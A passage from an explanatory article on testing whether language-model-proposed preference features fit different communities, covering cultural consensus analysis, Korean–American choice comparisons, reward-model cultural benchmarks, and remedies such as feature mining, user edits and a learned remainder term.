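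### Does the community share one list?

A single reference list is only appropriate if members largely agree about what belongs on it. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a test for a similar problem in anthropology, where an interviewer knows neither the right answers to a set of questions nor which people know them. The model assumes that each question has one correct answer within the culture and that people answer independently. Person $i$ knows an answer with probability $D_i$, and otherwise guesses among $L$ options. Someone with $D = 0.7$ would get $0.7 + 0.3/5 = 76$ per cent of five-option questions right. Two people give the same answer with probability

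$$D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$$

so the researcher can estimate everyone's knowledge from how often they agree, and then infer the answers by giving more weight to those who know more. In familiar domains this works with as few as four people.

To apply the method here, the builder asks each member whether each candidate feature should count in the decision, yes or no. The builder then calculates the agreement between every pair of members, corrects it for chance, puts the results in a matrix, and calculates the matrix's eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue measures the strength of the main pattern of agreement, and the second largest measures the next strongest. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is that a ratio of the largest to the second largest above 3 indicates one shared culture.

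Suppose 20 people fall into two camps of ten, perhaps by generation. If agreement is 0.6 within each camp and 0.1 between them, the eigenvalues are 7 and 5. The ratio is only 1.4, so the builder needs two lists. If agreement between the camps is 0.5 instead, the eigenvalues are 11 and 1, so one list will probably do.

The rule can easily overlook a minority. Suppose 18 people agree with one another at 0.6, and the other two agree with each other at 0.6 but not at all with the rest. The eigenvalues are 10.8 and 1.2, so the group passes with a ratio of 9. The builder should also look at individual scores, which would be zero for those two. The method calls these scores "competence", which is misleading when the subject is values. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) point out in *Carefully Considering Culture* that a high score only means that someone's answers are close to the majority's. *Harnessing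 Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of the method that allows several sets of shared answers in one sample.

Language models tend to agree too much when they play the members of a community, although using them would be cheaper than asking people. Pothugunta and Lalor prompted ten models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries would, and compared their answers with those of the real respondents. For each of 12 subjects, they averaged the results separately over five ethnically diverse countries and five more homogeneous ones. In 18 of these 24 averages, the models showed a stronger consensus than people did. On economic values, for instance, the models agreed with one another more than people did, yet their shared answer matched people's on only about 30 per cent of questions. Part of this consensus may be an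 artefact, because the method assumes independent informants and each model answered six versions of the prompt.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment* applied the test to panels of four personas, all played by one small Qwen model. The panels for all 20 countries passed easily, with a median ratio above 22. The personas all chose the same side in about 90% of scenarios, so the result shows that they resembled one another and is no evidence of how far people in those countries agree.

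### Comparing predictions

The second check uses choices. The procedure below is a proposal assembled from standard steps, not an established test.

1. Two groups, for example Korean and American families, choose between the same pairs of realistic care arrangements, each described in a paragraph.
2. The builder fits the feature weights separately for each group and predicts choices that were not used in the fitting.
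3. A second predictor learns from the same choices but can use the full text of the descriptions instead of only the listed features.
4. Participants see some of the pairs again about two weeks later.

Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are again invented):

| | American families | Korean families |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the listed features | 76% | 66% |
| Accuracy with the full text | 77% | 75% |
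| Same choice on the second occasion | 82% | 82% |

The full text improves predictions by 9 points for the Korean families and 1 point for the American families, so the descriptions probably contain something that matters to the Korean families and is missing from the list. This result, in the last row, rules out the conclusion a builder might draw from the first row alone, that Korean families choose less consistently.

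The repeated choices also let us estimate the upper limit on any predictor's accuracy. If someone picks her preferred option with probability $p$ each time, she makes the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A repeat rate of 82 per cent then gives $p = 0.9$, so the best possible predictor would be right 90 per cent of the time. If some pairs are harder to decide than others, the limit is lower, but it can't be below 82 per cent. People who remember their first answer will repeat it more often, which would make the estimated limit too high.

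The Korean gap may have causes other than a missing feature. The list may be adequate, but the model may score the options badly by Korean standards. To test this, members of the community can score the options themselves. If the listed features then predict as well as the full text, the model's scoring was at fault. Two features may also interact, as when cost matters only above the amount a family can afford, and a model that only adds up weighted features cannot represent this. If the gap remains after the builder has allowed for both, the builder can use the reference list to choose what to try next. If adding "she keeps her old neighbours" raised the Korean figure from 66 to 74 per cent, that would be much better evidence of a missing feature than either check alone.

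The test can also find no gap when a feature is missing, for example if homes near the old street always offer more family time too. If the descriptions never mention the neighbours, the full text cannot help either. The options therefore need to vary in ways the feature list leaves out.

Small studies will not detect such differences reliably. Suppose exactly one of the two predictors is right on a fifth of the choices. With 1,000 test choices per group, the standard error of the difference between the two gains, 9 points and 1 point, is about 2 points. With 100 per group it is over 6, so a study could easily miss a true difference of 8 points. Several choices from the same person are not independent, which raises these standard errors somewhat.

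### Experts' criteria and model judges

Two recent studies test features as well as outcomes because they examine separate criteria. People wrote the criteria in both studies, so neither tests features that a language model proposed.

For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, with weighted criteria for grading answers. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, whose colloquial names come from their red and green colours. A perfect answer earns 37 points, and mistakes lose points. An answer from the model Muse Spark missed both names, invented others and scored −26.

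Five models then graded the answers using the same criteria and weights. On a scale where a perfect answer scores 100, GPT-5.4's grades differed from the human expert's by 10.2 points on average, and Grok 4.3's by 13.0. Four of the five were too lenient on average. All five were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 points.

Abdoli and colleagues attribute this gap to implicit criteria, such as whether a phrase sounds authentically Iraqi, which a judge cannot check against a list of correct words. That is plausible, but they compared cultural with linguistic questions and left the comparison of implicit with explicit criteria to future work. Only one expert graded each answer, so it is also unclear how much two experts would have differed. Still, models can evidently misjudge an answer even when local experts have told them exactly what to look for. In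 the care example, people would still need to check the scores even if the feature list were perfect.

The study also shows how differences between raters can look like differences between cultures. Experts recorded cultural misattributions, such as assigning a term to the wrong place or meaning, about 117 times as often in answers about Iraq as in answers about Egypt. For invented facts, which are easier to identify objectively, the ratio was only 1.7. The Egyptian experts had graded more leniently, so Abdoli and colleagues do not conclude that models know Egypt better. A builder who has Korean and American participants rate care homes could check whether both groups use the scale the same way by giving them a few cases with clear answers.

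*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how a total score can hide what produced it. Three students of Korean language and literature graded 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria. The 24 essays by language models outscored the six by school students by an average of 18.35 points out of 100. Because the total is a sum, each criterion's contribution to the gap is the difference in average points on that criterion. Correct spelling and other written norms, together with a suitable register, contributed 8.19 points, or 44.7 per cent of the gap. The school students did better on creative content and natural Korean phrasing.

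The graders agreed fairly well on the totals, with a reliability of 0.82 for their combined scores, where 1 is perfect. Reliability was 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. These qualities are hard to judge consistently, even for three people with similar training, so a feature called "sounds natural" would be a poor choice for a preference model unless the model learned each user's standard.

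The rubric helped create the gap. It gives half of its points to expression, while the national framework the graders drew on gives it 10 out of 45. Before the graders helped write the criteria, they had also learned which essays in an earlier set came from models. The study includes only Korean readers, so it cannot show whether readers elsewhere would value the same qualities. But its method would work for comparing two communities. If a care program scores an option higher for one group than for another, the builder can calculate how much each feature contributes to the difference and ask members whether those contributions make sense.

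### Reward models and data from several countries

Most cultural tests of reward models concern outcomes. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 8,576 questions covering ten cultures. For each question, the reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four (chance is 25 per cent). The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5 per cent, ranging from 69.9 per cent in Arabic to 83.4 per cent in German. Many of the questions differ between cultures, so differences in difficulty may explain part of this range. Questions about values were the hardest overall.

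Language models wrote the benchmark's right answers from notes about the relevant culture and its wrong answers from notes about a mismatched culture. Human annotators checked 200 sets of answers per culture and mostly agreed with the labels. But they did not say which considerations made an answer better, so a reward model can do well on the benchmark without weighing the considerations that people in that culture use.

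One of the study's experiments comes closer to testing features. Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and edited the answers. Some edits changed the central cultural content but kept the name of the culture. Others removed the name, rephrased the answer or switched its language. The best reward models' scores changed most when the content changed, while weaker models' scores changed more with the surface edits. A builder could adapt this method by changing one reference feature at a time. For example, if a description is edited to say that the mother will live among strangers instead of her old neighbours, and none of the program's feature scores change, the program cannot represent the difference.

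Reward models also inherit biases from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma by having them score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

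The researchers then trained reward models on both bases with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and even with that much data, models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. The study compares words, not features, and includes no cultural groups. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so the leanings do not simply follow the developer's country.

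For the prediction test, a builder will probably base the full-text predictor on a language model and train it on a few thousand choices. If the base model already gives more weight to relationships, the predictor may predict the Korean families better even if the feature list is complete. Repeating the test with a second base model would help rule this out.

Large collections of human preferences can supply choices from several countries. Clifford and colleagues used one, PRISM, to compare lists of principles. Another, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from five countries, according to Abdoli and colleagues. They also report its finding that people's preferences are much more diverse than the answers models produce. If the candidate answers are too similar, a reward model cannot learn the preferences of people who like none of them, just as the hospital's program could not learn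 about harmony from plans that were all equally harmonious.

These collections record which answer people preferred, so by themselves they provide evidence about outcomes. But a builder could use them for the group-wise test by fitting a model's proposed features separately for each country. This test would work best for general chatbot answers, since few comparisons are likely to be about decisions such as where a parent should live.

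Other public data come mostly from English speakers. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that 76.3 per cent were in English. An estimated 25.9 per cent of internet users use English. Someone who writes in English may live anywhere, so the figure does not show the users' cultures, but it suggests that a builder who needs choices made in Korean by Korean families will have to collect them.

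## Ways to change the feature set, and what each achieves

When a check finds a fault in the feature list, the builder can change the request to the language model, derive the features from people's choices, or ask people for them. The remedies below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Few work equally well on missing, merged and low-ranked features, so it helps to know which fault the list has.

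### Asking the model differently

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model which culture to answer for. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using a 24-question survey that places countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. Each model took the survey 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of six countries. Luther and Brown then added up the gaps between the models' scores and each country's actual scores.

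With no country named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Naming the country reduced the total gap for seven of the eight, but the effect varied by country:

| Country named in the prompt | Change in the models' total gap from that country |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

When the prompt named France, every model gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France. When it named Japan, the models' answers gave free time so little importance that their scores on that dimension fell below Japan's real scores. These answers seem to reflect a foreigner's idea of Japan.

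Luther and Brown did not ask for features, so their results bear only indirectly on feature lists. A cultural prompt may recover a missing feature if the model has learned the consideration but does not list it by default, and it may move a low-ranked feature up. It could also add stereotypes. Asking in the community's language takes just as little effort, though its effects differ from model to model. A sensible compromise is to pool lists collected under several prompts and languages, then let members of the community remove features or add their own.

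### Writing criteria before judging

Zhang and colleagues, who built the cultural benchmark for reward models, also developed a method called Think-as-Locals. A language model first writes down criteria that suit the culture in question, then chooses the better of two answers. During training it receives a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It receives a further reward if its written reasoning makes the correct verdict more probable than it would be without that reasoning.

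This training raised Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from 62.6 to 78.8 on the benchmark's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 76.0 without it. But a rival method that also has the model reason before judging reached 75.5 after comparable training, so the structured criteria may account for only about 3 of the 16 points. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell most when they removed the reward for correct verdicts. Removing the reward for criteria mainly made the length of the model's answers more erratic.

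A model can earn both rewards with criteria that nobody in the culture would use, as long as they lead to the right verdict. The criteria also change from question to question, so they do not form a feature set with weights for a particular person. A builder could still run such a model on many decisions and collect its criteria as candidates for missing features.

### Letting users correct the inferences

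Wojtowicz and colleagues let participants edit what the program had inferred about them. After each choice, the program showed the three of its ten dimensions on which the two options differed most, with the preference it would infer from the choice. One group could affirm or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale (for films, from "skip" to "love"). The program used these responses to set its prior for the weights.

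The table shows how many percentage points this added to accuracy on held-out choices, compared with learning from choices alone on the same ten dimensions.

| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The loss of 0.7 points is small enough to be chance, so affirming and removing features did not help with films. Yet the participants who did it preferred the edited summary of their tastes to the unedited one, by a wider margin than participants in the dilemma study. Part of this mismatch may come from the analysis, because participants saw summaries made with provisional settings, and Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned the settings before measuring accuracy. Even so, a builder should not take users' approval as proof that the features are right, since people may like a profile because they helped to write it.

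Edits helped most when the program had data on only a few choices. That makes them a good remedy for a low-ranked feature, since a user can say "this matters to me" once instead of answering hundreds of questions. But the user has to see the feature first, and a system that shows only three at a time may never show it.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to choose between two mushrooms and say which features decided the choice. Their program treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant. It makes extra training pairs by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same winner. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and someone names one, that answer yields 31 extra pairs. The program needed fewer comparisons than one trained only on choices, especially when few features mattered, and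 giving reasons did not take people significantly longer.

The participants were 36 English speakers, mostly from Britain and the United States, who followed scoring rules the researchers gave them. People describing their own preferences often leave out what seems obvious, as in the free lists of the previous section. If the hospital's patient mentions only her autonomy because everyone knows that family harmony matters, the program would be trained up to 31 times to treat harmony as irrelevant.

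Both methods rely on the list being complete. The aunt can delete the inference that she values nursing, but she can't replace it with the mother's old street. The builder could easily add a box for "something else". The builder could also count how often users from each community remove every inference on the screen, since frequent removals suggest something is missing from the list.

### Mining features from a community's choices

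A program can look for patterns in the options people chose, instead of asking a model what might matter. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each case using a few patterns from a larger set. The autoencoder is applied to the difference between the embeddings of the two answers a person compared. The paper uses this method on seven datasets and distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. The hospital needs this distinction too, because its care plans may never differ in harmony, in which case choices between them can't show whether people value it.

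*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that just 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. One such concept is "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers".

A language model still has to name the patterns. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) extracted 32 patterns from 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5.1 described each pattern from the five pairs in which it was strongest. A smaller model then used each description to predict the pattern in 100 other pairs. Only 18 of the 32 descriptions passed. The other 14 patterns may be noise or real considerations that are hard to put into a short English phrase.

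If a Korean pattern combined visits from children with visits from old neighbours, GPT-5.1 might well label it "family closeness". Members of the community could look at the same five pairs and name the pattern themselves in a few minutes.

Wedgwood and colleagues also show how to compare two groups on one set of mined features. They estimated each feature's effect on the verdicts of human raters and, separately, on those of three language models. Emphasis on "concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes" rather than flexibility made all three models more likely to prefer an answer and people less likely to. The same calculation could compare Korean with American families. However, if American choices make up most of the data, the mined features will mainly reflect differences that matter to Americans, so a builder with enough Korean data should also mine it separately.

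Features derived from people's choices do not necessarily predict better than features derived from a description of the task. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics from both sources on four datasets. Using four criteria derived from task descriptions, language models correctly predicted 68.2 per cent of people's verdicts. Four existing methods that derive rubrics from preferences reached 67.5 to 68.7 per cent. The task-based criteria were more generic, though, and applied more often to prompts from other datasets than to prompts from their own. Roy and colleagues' preference-based criteria applied more often to prompts from the dataset they were derived from, by 7.5 points. Preference-based criteria may therefore capture more of what is particular to a community, but the study did not compare communities.

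Their own method reached only 65.0 per cent at first, then 68.6 per cent when they kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. They note, for example, that many pairs differ in length, but people prefer the longer answer only about half the time. Dropping such criteria makes sense for a shared standard, but it can harm a model that learns individual preferences. If half the people like long answers and half dislike them, the longer answer is preferred half the time, yet length is one of the most useful features for telling people apart.

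*PReMISE* also contains a useful test for merged features, which allows two criteria to merge only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. In the hospital, a doctor can ask for the patient's consent and still contradict a senior colleague, so respect for persons and deference to rank would stay separate. A language model applies the test in *PReMISE*, but community members could apply it to a short list by looking for a counterexample for each pair.

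### Adding features when the current ones fail

A program can also wait until its features fail to explain someone's behaviour and then look for another. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, describe a robot system called ALGAE that works in this way:

1. The robot learns weights for its current features from a person's demonstration.
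2. It computes the best path according to those weights.
3. GPT-4o compares this path with the demonstration, names one feature that explains the difference, and writes code to measure it.
4. The robot adds the feature and learns the weights again. It repeats the process until its path is close enough to the person's.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop, wherever the goal was. On a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst, ALGAE scored 0.90. Asking GPT-4o for all the features at once gave a score of 0.53, because it proposed many irrelevant ones. The advantage was smaller in other tasks. When the arm had to keep away from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66, about the same as a version in which GPT-4o guessed both the features and their weights (0.67).

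The experiment also made the last step easier than it would be in practice. The researchers judged whether the robot's path was close enough by comparing it with the demonstration on the true features, which a builder doesn't know. They add that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants. If a model is shown that the aunt prefers the care home round the corner, it might propose "short journey for visitors", which would fit her choice without being her reason.

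ALGAE's paper cites an alternative, feature-expansive reward learning, in which people teach the robot a missing feature through targeted supervision. This takes more of their time, but they can teach features that a language model would not propose.

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, add a safeguard against bad proposals. Their program predicts labels, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, from a small number of concepts, often about five. It repeatedly drops one concept and asks a language model for replacements, showing the model only part of the data. The rest of the data decides whether a replacement stays. In the simplest version, a new concept replaces the old one with probability

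$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\text{held-out labels given the new concept})}{p(\text{held-out labels given the old concept})}\right\}$$

The search always accepts a concept that predicts the held-out labels better. If a concept makes those labels a tenth as probable, the search accepts it 10 per cent of the time, which lets it escape dead ends. Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some regularity conditions, the search settles on the concepts that predict best, even if the model's initial expectations are poor.

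That is a stronger guarantee than any other method in this section offers, but the search can only select from concepts that the model proposes. The best five concepts for the whole population may exclude one that matters greatly to a minority, so the builder should run the search separately for each community. If the builder suspects that the model's expectations are misleading, they can hide what the labels mean and ask for a concept that predicts "some label Y". For a care decision, this might keep the model from relying on standard ideas about elderly parents.

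Both methods can help only after a visible failure, so neither will detect a missing feature that always varies with a listed one, as in the coffee-cup study by Bobu and colleagues.

### Asking people first

The most direct way to fix a missing feature is to add it from the reference list in the members' own words. The members should also describe what low and high scores look like and score a few options as examples, so that the model does not supply its own meaning for the feature.

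A language model can also find features for one person by interviewing them. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 interview 30 people in Japanese about what they find beautiful. Each person answered 35 questions and rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. Claude then proposed features based on the interview and the photographs whose ratings the program had predicted worst. The table shows the average error on new photographs.

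| Predictor | With interviews | Without interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Image network with no named features | – | 0.561 |
| Named features only | 0.619 | 0.616 |
| Both together | 0.549 | 0.552 |

The study by Abe and colleagues gives little evidence that interviews improve predictions. They conclude that the interviews were crucial, because only the combination that used them beat the network by a statistically significant margin. But the two combinations differ by just 0.003, and the named features alone did slightly worse with interviews than without. The participants were all in their twenties, and 25 of them were men. Photographs may also be a hard case for interviews, since people can probably explain what matters in their mother's care better than why they like a picture.

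In a second part of the study, each participant predicted the ratings of five others after reading their interview summaries and seeing 255 of their ratings. These predictions were worse than every program's and nearly always erred towards the predictor's own taste. This is a reason to ask the people concerned instead of someone who knows them, since a builder who relies on one local expert for a feature list might get that expert's priorities.

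### Keeping an unnamed remainder

Abe and colleagues got their best results by combining named features with a network that has none. A preference model can do the same by adding a term $r(x)$, which a network learns from the full description of an option:

$$u(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + \dots + w_n f_n(x) + r(x)$$

This remainder can capture part of what the list misses, which reduces the error in the listed features' weights. In the hospital example, omitting harmony changed autonomy's weight from 1 to −0.24. If the remainder recovers half of harmony's effect, autonomy's fitted weight becomes +0.27, which is too low but has the right sign. If the remainder recovers all of the effect, the weight is correct.

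The builder has to limit how much the remainder can explain. With no limit, the remainder could also absorb the effect of autonomy, and the weight on autonomy would mean nothing. If the limit is too strict, the listed features will absorb the effect of harmony as before.

Wedgwood and colleagues give some idea of how much a remainder might add. They measured how well different features predict a language model's verdicts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 32 patterns from the sparse autoencoder, 18 of which had reliable names, scored 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained on the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those 32 had reliable names. The trained network scored higher partly because it also saw the user's prompt. The verdicts also came from models, not people, but a list of nameable features can evidently miss much of what drives a choice.

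Learning a remainder takes plenty of data. Wojtowicz and colleagues had 20 choices per person, and unnamed dimensions predicted no better than named ones. Abe and colleagues first trained a network on average ratings from a large dataset, then adapted it to each person using about 210 photographs. A builder could similarly learn the remainder from a whole community's choices and adjust it for each member.

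Users cannot inspect or dispute a remainder, so it is better as a backup than as a replacement for the missing feature. But its size can help reveal gaps in the feature list. If the remainder accounts for a tenth of the predicted differences between options for American families and half for Korean families, the list probably needs more work for the Korean families.

### Would a longer list solve the problem?

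Someone might object that these remedies are unnecessary, because a language model can produce 500 features as easily as ten, and the program can learn a weight of zero for those that don't matter.

But each extra weight takes data to estimate. As a rough rule, fitting $p$ weights to $n$ choices raises the average prediction error on new choices, measured as log loss, by

$$\frac{p}{2n}$$

For the hospital's patient, leaving out harmony raises the log loss by about 0.20. With 100 answers from her, including 40 irrelevant features would raise it by the same amount. The rule's estimate of this second increase is too low when there are nearly as many features as answers. A prior that pulls weights towards zero makes the increase smaller, but then someone has to decide how strongly to pull each weight. If the language model decides, the problem of low-ranked features returns.

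A long list can also contain fewer distinctions than it seems to. Roy and colleagues calculated how many independent directions each rubric's scores used. One rubric of 20 criteria used ten, while their own list of 20 used 15. If a model adds "courtesy", "dignity" and "consideration" to "respect" but scores all four by how polite the doctor sounds, the longer list still doesn't separate deference to rank from respect for persons. Feng and colleagues point out that even "smoking status" has endless refinements, such as whether a patient has quit. No list can contain them all, so something has to determine which ones the model includes.

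The objection holds for candidate features. A long list of candidates adds little burden if the builder then uses people's choices to select a short list, as in the search by Feng and colleagues. Pooling choices across a community also spreads the work of estimating the weights among its members. But the builder should select features separately for each community, or the larger community's choices will determine which features are kept.

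### Choosing a remedy

This table matches the remedies to what the checks might find. The matches are based partly on the evidence above and partly on inference, because none of these studies has compared the remedies on the same feature list.

| What the builder finds | Remedy to try first | If that is not enough | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can explain a missing consideration but does not list it | Ask again with the community named, in several languages | Add it from the reference list | Stereotypes |
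| Members name a consideration that the model never proposes | Add it in their words, with examples they have scored | Interview more members | One person's priorities may stand for everyone's |
| One feature covers two considerations | Split it if an option could score high on one and low on the other | Create options in which the two differ | The model may score both parts alike |
| A listed feature hardly affects predictions for people who say it matters | Widen its prior | Let users rate it directly | More questions for each user |
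| The full text predicts much better than the list, and nobody knows why | Mine that community's choices and have members name the patterns | Keep an unnamed remainder | The options may never vary in what is missing |
| The features fail on particular choices | Have a model propose one feature at a time and test it on held-out choices | Have people teach the feature | A plausible feature may fit the choices without being the reason |
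| Users approve of their profiles, but predictions do not improve | Go by the predictions and look for a missing feature | Add a box for "something else" | People may leave out what seems obvious |
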